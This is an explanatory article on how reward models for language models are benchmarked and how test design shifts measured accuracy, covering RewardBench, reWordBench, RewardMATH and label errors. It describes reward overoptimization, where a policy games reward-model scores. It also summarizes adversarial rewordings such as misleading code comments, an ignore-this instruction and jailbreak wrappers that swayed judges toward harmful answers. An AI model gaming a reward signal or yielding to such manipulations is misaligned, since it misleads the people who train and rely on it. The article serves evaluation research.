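# How Reward Models Are Tested, and How the Design of the Test Changes Their Measured Accuracy

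## What a reward model does and what its accuracy measures

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores to train a model to give better answers, or to choose the best of several answers a model has produced. Before relying on a reward model, they usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts and answers for which people or programs have already determined which answer is better. The main result is the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of test items on which it gives the better answer a higher score.

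Reward models are needed because nobody can write a rule for many of the qualities people want in an answer. A program can test code, for example, but it can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. People can still say which of two letters they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

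Developers can do without a reward model where an automatic check exists. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, every training prompt had a programmatic test of correctness, and a separate reward model would have risked adding noise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses checkers for logic, code and science questions and a reward model for tasks that have no such check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes every reward in its RLHF stage from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a publicly available reward model. A newer option is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model checks the criteria, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that they make the reward depend strongly on the quality of the model doing the checking, so that model still needs testing.

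### Three uses for the score

A reward model scores answers produced by a language model called the policy. The simplest way to use the two together is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy produces N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The gain comes from using more computing power to answer each prompt, without changing the policy.

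Data filtering starts the same way but saves the highest-scoring answers for later use. In rejection sampling, a common form, developers draw a batch of answers for each prompt and train the policy further on the top-scoring ones. Lambert reports that successful attempts have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy directly on the reward model's scores. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. PPO then adjusts the policy's parameters to make an answer more likely if it scored higher than a second learned model predicted, and less likely if it scored lower. The updated policy answers a new batch, and the cycle repeats. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the scores that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. They measure this change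 with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. PPO uses the size of every score, whereas best-of-N only needs the reward model to rank a good answer first in a short list.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Human comparisons come in pairs, but a reward model has to score one answer at a time. The usual bridge is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer (the one people preferred), $y_r$ for the rejected answer and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer as

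$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing the following loss, averaged over all the pairs in the training data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

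Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, so the probability of the recorded preference is 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 82%, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 18% and the loss about 1.70, and training would change the scores much more.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't constrain how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Because a score of 2.0 has no fixed meaning by itself, tests of reward models check the order of answers within a prompt.

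### Classifiers, process models and judges

The standard reward model trained this way is a classifier, which outputs one number per answer. To build it, developers replace the layer of a language model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the modified model with the loss above.

A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning. Its training data need a label on every step, such as correct, neutral or incorrect. Users must also decide how to combine the step scores, for instance by taking the mean or the minimum. A generative judge is a language model that reads instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, and writes a verdict, often after an explanation. Some judges are ordinary chat models with a suitable prompt, while others are trained specifically for the task.

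*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed how these types compare on reasoning problems. In some settings, generative judges typically beat classifiers built on the same model, especially at picking the best of several candidates, though they usually take longer to score. Process reward models often helped with selection in multi-step problems. Their advantage was less clear in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores left more room for a policy to raise its reward without reasoning better.

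### Accuracy is always accuracy over something

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a formal definition of pairwise accuracy. They assume a true reward $r_G$, which nobody observes directly, and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of answers to a prompt $x$. The accuracy of a reward model $r$ is then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \mathrm{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\big\}\Big).$$

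Accuracy on a prompt is the fraction of answer pairs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward $r_G$. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the mean over those prompts. A benchmark has a finite list of pairs and uses labels in place of $r_G$, so accuracy is the fraction of those pairs that the reward model orders as the labels do. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy this way, with half credit when two answers get equal scores. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

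The definition considers only which answer scores higher, not how far apart the scores are, although Razin and colleagues prove that this distance affects how fast a policy learns. Accuracy also depends on the prompts and pairs of answers used to measure it. The subscript $\mathcal{D}$ marks this dependence, but published scores tend to leave it out.

A reward model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of pairs in the benchmark. In an invented example, a reward model always recognizes an off-topic answer but cannot detect a wrong number in an otherwise good answer, so on pairs that test for wrong numbers it is right half the time on average. One benchmark has 100 pairs, with an off-topic rejected answer in 90 of them and a wrong number in the other 10. The model's expected accuracy is 90 + 5 = 95%. Another benchmark has 20 off-topic pairs and 80 with wrong numbers, and the expected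 accuracy is 20 + 40 = 60%. The reward model is the same in both cases, and both benchmarks are labelled correctly. It would be little help to someone whose policy stays on topic but often gets numbers wrong, whichever benchmark they had consulted.

Published results contain gaps of this size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared open reward models across several benchmarks. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1% on RewardBench, which had become the standard test, but 64.4% on the part of Preference Proxy Evaluations that covers answers that are unambiguously right or wrong. Across 31 leading open models, a rise on RewardBench from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently come with higher scores on other benchmarks.

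Someone training a policy needs the reward model to be accurate on the answers that policy produces. Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark figure may mislead when the training prompts or the policy's answers differ substantially from those in the benchmark. The policy's answers also shift during training toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

That pressure leads to overoptimization, in which pushing a policy towards higher reward-model scores makes its answers worse by the true standard. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the true standard measurable by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, then optimized policies against the smaller models.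 The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-N sampling and PPO. For best-of-N, the curve fitted $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Training the reward model on more data raised the gold scores and reduced the decline. The exact curves may not carry over to human judgement, because the gold standard was itself a model, but the rise and fall illustrates why a reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still fail under heavy optimization.

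### RewardBench and its successor

The builder of a benchmark determines $\mathcal{D}$ by selecting the prompts and deciding how to verify the labels, who or what produces the chosen answers, in what way the rejected answers should be worse, and how many rejected answers to compare with each chosen one. A scoring rule then turns the results into a percentage. Finally, the builder may check whether reward models with high percentages also do well in use.

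*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Until then, developers had tested reward models mostly on held-out preference data, where disagreement between human annotators capped accuracy at about 60% to 70%. RewardBench instead favours pairs of answers with a verifiable reason to prefer one, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher. The items fall into four sections.

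| Section | Items | Typical contrast between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough answer against a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers of similar quality, or a rejected answer that reads well but misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal against compliance for harmful requests; a helpful reply against a refusal for harmless ones with alarming words |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code against buggy code; correct mathematics against incorrect |

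The original overall score also included older preference test sets, weighted half as much as the other sections. The best open model in the 2024 results, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, had an overall score of 89.0, combining section scores as different as 97.3% on Reasoning and 76.8% on Chat Hard.

Scores on RewardBench soon rose above 90%, but not all of the progress was independent. Liu and colleagues, who developed Skywork-Reward-V2, found that 16 of the top 20 models on the benchmark shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

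*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased queries from real users. In five of its six domains, each item has one chosen answer and three rejected ones, and the reward model must score the chosen answer highest, which lowers the chance level to 25%. These domains are Factuality, Precise Instruction Following (constraints such as avoiding a given letter), Math, Safety and Focus (whether an answer stays on topic). The sixth, Ties, has questions with several equally correct answers and uses its own scoring rule.

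A single reward model's accuracy can vary widely between domains. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which the Rufus-Air recipe uses, scored 96.4% on Focus and 50.0% on Precise Instruction Following. *Rufus-Air* reports a similar weakness in practice. It describes instruction-following prompts as unsuitable for its RLHF stage because the reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The gap persists in newer work such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), where the small judge Qwen3-4B averaged 80.4% on RewardBench and 55.8% on RewardBench 2 without Ties. These results leave open how much of the drop comes from the reward models and how much from the design of the test.

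## Choosing the prompts and checking the labels

Benchmark builders can take prompts from public test sets or collect new ones. New prompts take much more work, mainly because someone has to establish the correct answers. A public set such as MATH, a collection of competition problems, already has an answer key that can be used to label answers right or wrong. RewardBench takes its prompts from public sets, and several later benchmarks start from RewardBench's prompts.

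Public prompts may already be in a reward model's training data, a problem called contamination. Developers build reward models from language models trained on web text, which may include test questions and their solutions. The preference data they then use to train the reward model may contain the same prompts. A reward model can therefore score the right answer highest because it saw that answer in training, and still fail on a new problem of equal difficulty.

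Reuse also undermines any claim that a benchmark predicts downstream results, meaning the quality of the answers people get when they use the reward model. Suppose a builder takes prompts from MATH and then checks the benchmark against best-of-N sampling on MATH. Reward models trained on leaked MATH solutions will do better than the others on both, so the two sets of results will correlate even if neither predicts performance on new problems. Malik and colleagues see this risk in the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, which draws on five public tests, including MATH.

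Most of RewardBench 2's prompts come from unreleased queries in WildChat, a project that collects chatbot conversations from consenting users. These queries supply every domain except Safety and Ties. The Safety prompts come from an existing dataset called CoCoNot, and the researchers wrote the Ties questions with some help from AI models. Classifiers rated the quality of the WildChat queries and sorted them by topic, and the researchers inspected them by hand. The researchers also compared their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations to rule out overlap. Further manual checks and filtering cut the initial pool of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

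The overlap check protects the comparison with downstream results. It doesn't prevent developers from training on the prompts after publication, or from picking whichever of their models scores best on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the original RewardBench, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for outside developers' reward models than for those the team had trained.

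That evidence is suggestive at best. Among 17 of the team's own reward models, the correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the team deliberately made three of those models bad by training them on reversed preferences, and including models of such different quality raises the correlation. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90. The leading outside models have similar scores near the top of RewardBench, which would weaken their correlation even if nobody had tuned a model to the benchmark.

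### Rewording the old test

A more direct check is to keep RewardBench's items and change their wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change, each meant to preserve which answer is better. Some follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Others imitate the noise of real use by adding typing errors, paraphrasing with a language model, or converting the text to speech and transcribing it back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. The paraphrases and other machine-made rewrites had only small-scale manual checks, so a few may have altered the meaning.

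The researchers tested seven classifiers and three generative judges, chosen from the top of the RewardBench rankings in December 2024. The table shows results for two of the classifiers and one judge. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the change, on the items the change applies to.

| Change to the input | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | GRM-Llama3-8B | Self-taught-evaluator-70B (judge) |
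|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 90% → 88% | 89% → 88% |
| Text to speech and back | 91% → 77% | 90% → 71% | 91% → 81% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 90% → 51% | 91% → 59% |
| Chosen answer quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 58% | 92% → 87% |
| Prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher (Rot-13) | 91% → 66% | 92% → 28% | 92% → 78% |
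| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 91% → 86% | 84% → 79% |
| "# bad" on each line of correct code, "# good" on faulty code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 32% | 98% → 63% |
| Faulty code pasted after the correct code's final line, and vice versa | 93% → 15% | 96% → 50% | 98% → 81% |
| Prompt wrapped in a jailbreak (third of four) | 91% → 87% | 89% → 39% | 91% → 12% |

With the misleading code comments, eight of the ten models preferred the faulty program to the correct one more than half the time. When the researchers put "# bad" on both programs, accuracy changed by at most seven points for eight of the ten, so the drop in accuracy came from the contrast between the comments. The jailbreaks are prompts that tell a chatbot never to refuse. With one of them added, the judge in the last column preferred the harmful answer to the refusal 88% of the time.

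The order of the models changed too. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original items no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes, so someone choosing a reward model by its RewardBench rank would often have chosen a different one after a change that shouldn't matter.

Wu and colleagues suggest that overfitting to the benchmark may explain part of the high original scores. The losses in accuracy alone don't establish this, because Cyrillic letters or a cipher could also cause errors in a reward model that had never been exposed to RewardBench prompts. But the losses show that a score of 90% or more on the original wording is weak evidence of how accurate a model will be on the same questions in a slightly different form.

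The paper also tries a remedy. Its training data give each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a rating $s$, and the researchers had a language model write a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of every answer. They then trained a reward model $r$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, with a weight $\alpha$ that they set to 10.

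| RewardBench section | Standard training, before and after changes | With the paraphrase penalty, before and after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the losses in every section, including losses from changes very different from paraphrasing. It lowered scores on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and on Safety the standard model still scored higher on the changed items. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples helped less. The reward model trained with the penalty also led to better outputs than the standard one, both in best-of-N sampling with 64 answers per prompt and in training on the answers selected that way. These outputs won up to 59% of comparisons judged by a language model.

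Later papers have also used reWordBench, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which evaluates a different training method. But a model that grades consistently under rewording may still fail to detect bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that rewording a correct solution barely changed the grades of leading process reward models, and that the same models often missed deliberately corrupted reasoning.

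### How builders label the answers

New prompts don't come with labels showing which responses are correct. RewardBench 2 illustrates most of the ways to create these labels, because Malik and colleagues used a different method in each domain.

The most dependable label comes from a program that checks a rule exactly. In Precise Instruction Following, a short function tests whether an answer obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter "u". The function checks nothing else, so a poor answer that obeys the rule could be chosen over a good one that breaks it. The team took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped the rules that most harmed the writing and checked every item by hand.

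For mathematics, the team had several language models each solve a problem five times and used the most common result as the reference answer. This majority vote fails when the models share a mistake. It also needs software to recognize that two results are equal, which is hard when they differ in rounding or units. The team used a small language model for the matching, found that it also made errors, and verified every item by hand.

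Factuality labels rely on agreement between two language models. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers in each item. The team discarded about 30% of items because the two models disagreed. It only spot-checked the rest, so an error shared by both models could remain in the labels. Discarding these items probably also removed some of the hardest ones, which a reward model would be most likely to get wrong.

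In Focus, the rejected answers respond to an altered version of the prompt, so the labels come from how the answers were made. The researchers verified this method but did not check the individual items.

Where none of these checks works, builders use human preference, with the same disagreements that limited the older preference test sets. For Safety, the team combined a written rubric, GPT-4o's verdicts and a manual check of every item, and left out categories of request where people disagree about what a model should do. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves the disputed cases untested.

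### How wrong labels limit a score

Labelling errors put a ceiling on measured accuracy. Let $e$ be the share of pairs with the wrong answer marked as chosen, and $a$ the reward model's true accuracy. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the reward model's own errors, its measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

The first part counts the pairs where both the reward model and the label are right. The second counts the pairs where both are wrong, which the benchmark records as successes.

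| True accuracy | Measured with 5% wrong labels | Measured with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% |
| 90% | 86% | 74% |
| 80% | 77% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A perfect reward model can't score above 95% on a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, or above 80% on one with 20%. Wrong labels also reduce the measured differences between reward models. The scores of two models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% differ by only nine points when 5% of labels are wrong and by six when 20% are, so a benchmark needs more items to tell the models apart.

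A reward model can score above the ceiling only if it tends to repeat the mistakes in the labels. This can happen when the same annotators or the same language model provided both its training preferences and the test labels.

### Two datasets with doubtful labels

Early work on reward models commonly used HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose the better answer in every pair four times. They removed pairs with a toxic chosen answer, pairs with identical or empty answers, and pairs on which GPT-4's choices split two against two. GPT-4 preferred the answer that people had rejected in 20,938 of the 72,652 remaining training pairs (29%) and in 479 of 1,063 pairs (45%) in one of the test sets.

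Those percentages measure disagreement with GPT-4, not human error. GPT-4 had instructions to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, and the original annotators may have weighed them differently. The choice of labeller also affects which reward models score well. On the cleaned mixed test set, Starling-34B came first with 80.2%, while Beaver-7B scored 46.3%. The Starling models were trained on AI feedback, so preferences shared with GPT-4 may explain some of that lead. They probably don't explain all of it, because Starling-34B's scores also tracked human ratings reasonably well in a separate comparison.

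The second case is PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of about 800,000 human labels on single steps of mathematical solutions. RewardBench's mathematics pairs derive from it. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, a 2024 paper by Kim, Kang and colleagues, introduced a rival mathematics benchmark. The paper's project page states that about 20% of PRM800K's annotations are incorrect. It attributes this figure to "recent findings" without naming any, so readers have no audit to check.

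Other evidence shows only that some of the labels are open to question. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists two user queries about incorrect data or step ratings on PRM800K's public page. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) reports dropping about 20% of its step-labelled data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous. That number is similar to the one in the claim about PRM800K, but it comes from a different dataset and nothing connects it to the claim. For comparison, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a manual check of 450 automatically generated step labels for a code-testing task, which corrected 46 of them (about 10%).

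PRM800K is still useful for training. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ProcessBench* that a process reward model fine-tuned on PRM800K located errors in solutions better than existing process reward models did.

Even a 20% error rate in step labels wouldn't make 20% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs wrong. A pair needs one correct and one incorrect solution, and a mislabelled step may not change which is which. As a rough check, the classifier internlm2-20b-reward scored 94% on these pairs in reWordBench, and 95% after the swap of answer formats. If 20% of the pairs were wrong, a classifier that always preferred the correct solution would score only 80%. Either the pair labels are much more accurate than the claim suggests, or the classifier relied on some other difference between the human and machine solutions that matched the labels.

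### Picking the items on which reward models disagree

Checking labels by hand is expensive, and many of the checks tell a builder little, because every good reward model ranks the easy pairs correctly. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, label only the pairs on which two reward models differ most. They first rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models $A$ and $B$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the discrepancy is

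$$D = \Big|\big[r_A(x,y_1)-r_A(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r_B(x,y_1)-r_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|.$$

If $A$ scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.2 while $B$ scores them 0.3 and 0.6, the differences are 0.7 and −0.3, and $D$ is 1.0. If both reward models score them 0.9 and 0.2, $D$ is zero and the pair can't distinguish the models.

The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six public test sets, which they had rewritten to reduce contamination, and collected five answers to each prompt from a set of 20 language models. For each of the 45 possible pairings of the ten reward models, they took the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy between the two reward models and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better. A reward model earned a win when it agreed with Claude and its opponent didn't. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to rank the reward models.

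The ranking differed sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 results with 84.1%, came last and agreed with Claude on 24.9% of its items. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2, came first with 91.6%.

These percentages cover only the pairs on which two reward models disagreed most sharply, so they are not accuracies in the usual sense. One of the two models has to be right about each pair, so the ten agreement rates must average close to 50%, and they do (49.9%). A reward model with a rate of 24.9% was usually wrong in its sharpest disagreements with the other nine, but it could still rank most ordinary pairs correctly.

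The result also depends on Claude's preferences. In one published example, the prompt asks what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers correctly dismiss the myth of mass suicide, and Claude preferred the more comprehensive one, so the reward model that chose the other lost the point without making a factual mistake. However, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 pairs, and two other language models agreed nearly as often. The rescaling is another concern, because one extreme score compresses all of a reward model's other score differences. The opposing model's strongest preferences then largely determine which pairs are used to compare the two.

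The method needed 450 judgements, compared with 10,000 to label every pair of answers in the pool. The ranking stayed much the same over five runs with different random samples. The method saves fewer judgements as reward models are added, because the number of match-ups grows roughly with the square of the number of models. At ten pairs per match-up, 46 reward models would need up to 10,350 judgements, more than labelling the whole pool. Each new model also needs new judgements against every earlier one, whereas a fixed benchmark can test it with existing labels.

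## Choosing the correct answers: written by people or by models

Each test item needs a correct answer, and public problem sets often include solutions written by people that take little work to reuse. A test builder can also sample answers from language models until one is correct, or have a model rewrite the human solution. The choice affects measured accuracy because the rejected answers usually come from models. If the chosen answers come from people, the two answers in a pair differ in authorship as well as correctness, and a reward model can pick the correct one by detecting whether a person or a model wrote it.

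Each of RewardBench's 447 mathematics items pairs a reference solution written by a person with a wrong solution from a base version of GPT-4, which had no preference training. Lambert and colleagues give mathematics and code equal weight in the Reasoning section, so the mathematics items make up half of that section's score and a ninth of the original overall score.

People writing solutions tend to skip steps that a reader can do mentally. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that the human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens (words or pieces of words), while model-generated step-by-step solutions averaged 407.1.

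RewardBench guards against the opposite length bias. Earlier research had found that reward models tend to score longer answers higher, so Lambert and colleagues made the chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. A reward model therefore can't do well just by favouring long answers, but it can still do well by favouring short ones. The paper acknowledges that the formats of the reasoning items might contain spurious correlations.

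### A pair that a word count can solve

In one RewardBench problem, the task is to find the smallest positive integer $k$ for which $240k$ is a perfect cube. Since $240 = 2^4 \cdot 3 \cdot 5$, and every exponent in a perfect cube's prime factorization is a multiple of three, $k$ must be $2^2 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 5^2 = 900$. The human solution reaches 900 in two steps and omits the rule about exponents.

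The rejected solution has eight steps. It states the rule and explains each step, but it drops a factor of 2 when it rewrites $2 \times 2 \times 60$ as $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 15$. It then treats 240 as $2^3 \cdot 3 \cdot 5$, which equals 120, and arrives at 225.

A reward model that checks the mathematics has to detect the missing factor. A rule that always picks the shorter answer also gets this item right, without checking either solution. A reward model that favours full explanations might well choose the wrong solution because it looks more careful.

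RewardBench's results suggest that such preferences had a large effect. On the mathematics items, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small classifier with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 95.1%, while GPT-4o scored 72.5% as a judge and Claude 3 Opus scored 61.1%. It is hard to believe that the small model was so much better at checking mathematics, especially since it scored only 48.8% to 68.3% on code across six programming languages, while GPT-4o scored 93.9% to 98.2%.

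The lowest scores on the mathematics items were 4.3%, for OpenAssistant's reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, and 8.7%, for Beaver-7b-v1.0-reward. A model can score this far below chance only if it responds to some consistent difference between the two kinds of solution and gives the wrong kind the higher score.

Process reward models can be biased towards short solutions because of how they combine step scores. If a model multiplies its step scores together, a two-step solution with 0.95 on each step gets $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$, while an eight-step solution with 0.97 on each step gets $0.97^8 \approx 0.78$. The longer solution scores lower overall even though each of its steps scored higher. To reduce this bias, Kim and colleagues used the geometric mean, $\left(\prod_i s_i\right)^{1/n}$, where $s_i$ is the score of step $i$ and $n$ is the number of steps. This gives the two solutions scores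 of 0.95 and 0.97.

### RewardMATH

RewardMATH, the rival benchmark that Kim and colleagues released in October 2024, also uses MATH problems but changes both the chosen and the rejected answers. A language model rewrote each human solution to produce the chosen answer, and the nine rejected answers are wrong solutions from various models. A reward model gets an item right only if it scores the chosen answer above all nine, which random scoring would achieve 10% of the time.

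Because this standard is strict, the benchmark also reports mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If the chosen solution to problem $i$ comes in position $\text{rank}_i$ among the ten, and there are $n$ problems, then

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}.$$

The chosen solution scores 1 if it is ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if last. A reward model that always ranked it second would have an accuracy of 0% but an MRR of 0.5, well above the 0.29 expected from random ordering.

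The reward models ranked differently on the new test than on RewardBench's mathematics items. Kim and colleagues report that Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, which had been among the leaders on RewardBench's items, scored below Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had ranked last. InternLM2-7b-reward came first on the new test.

The reversal between Oasst and Beaver was probably very small. In their 2025 paper, the same researchers report 7.0% for Oasst and 7.2% for Beaver on a test with the same design, a difference of about one problem in 500. Both scores are below the 10% expected from guessing. But Oasst lost its whole lead. On pairs of the RewardBench kind, it had scored 95.1% to Beaver's 60.4%. InternLM2-7b-reward scored 37.3% on the harder test.

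Most generative judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH, with the GPT-4 family as the main exception. The judges rated each solution separately, and most gave correct and incorrect solutions the same rating. RewardMATH counts a tie as a failure because the correct solution has to score strictly higher than the others. The near-zero scores therefore don't show that these judges preferred incorrect solutions.

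### AceMath's comparison

In *AceMath*, a report on NVIDIA's mathematics models, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare results from the two benchmarks. They describe accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics items as saturated, and note that most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. They suggest that the condensed style of the human solutions may partly explain the high RewardBench scores.

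| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 22.2% |
| InternLM2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 72.5% | 26.0% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 78.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 68.9% |

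Skywork's process reward model scores 20 points below ArmoRM on the first benchmark but 31 points above it on the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that human solutions leave out steps that this model needs.

The last two rows show that a reward model can do well on both tests. AceMath-72B-RM was trained on solutions by 14 language models. Its developers had noticed that models write much shorter reasoning when the prompt contains short worked examples, so they included short answers produced this way for 2,000 multiple-choice problems. They credit the variety of the training solutions for the results, though a model with 72 billion parameters also has an advantage over classifiers a tenth of its size.

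The comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from replacing the human solutions, because RewardMATH also changed the source and number of wrong answers. The accuracy expected from random guessing also fell from 50% to 10%, so most scores would have dropped even if the style of the solutions had stayed the same.

### Changing only the author of the correct answer

One comparison among the sixteen benchmark designs in the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues isolates the effect of who wrote the correct answer. They kept the problems, the reward models and the wrong answers the same, with one wrong answer per item, and only replaced each human solution with GPT-4o's rewrite of it. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy with the human solution and the second is accuracy with the rewrite.

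| Reward model | Wrong answers from the GPT-4 base model | Wrong answers from a mix of models |
|---|---|---|
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% → 20.2% | 79.5% → 50.6% |
| InternLM2-7b-reward | 94.9% → 79.3% | 88.5% → 75.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 98.7% → 87.8% | 73.4% → 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8% → 98.1% | 66.4% → 68.9% |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 89.3% → 98.6% | 27.8% → 68.9% |
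| ReasonEval-7B (process reward model) | 14.8% → 38.8% | 32.7% → 60.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 79.9% → 80.0% | 87.1% → 86.1% |

Human solutions helped some reward models and hurt others. Oasst lost 75 points in the first column, which the researchers attribute to a length bias. GRM-llama3-8B gained 41 points in the second column. Before the rewrite, it had preferred a wrong model-written solution to a correct human one almost three-quarters of the time. Among the 14 reward models tested, the rewrite moved Oasst from fifth to eleventh on the mixed wrong answers, and GRM-llama3-8B from thirteenth to joint fifth.

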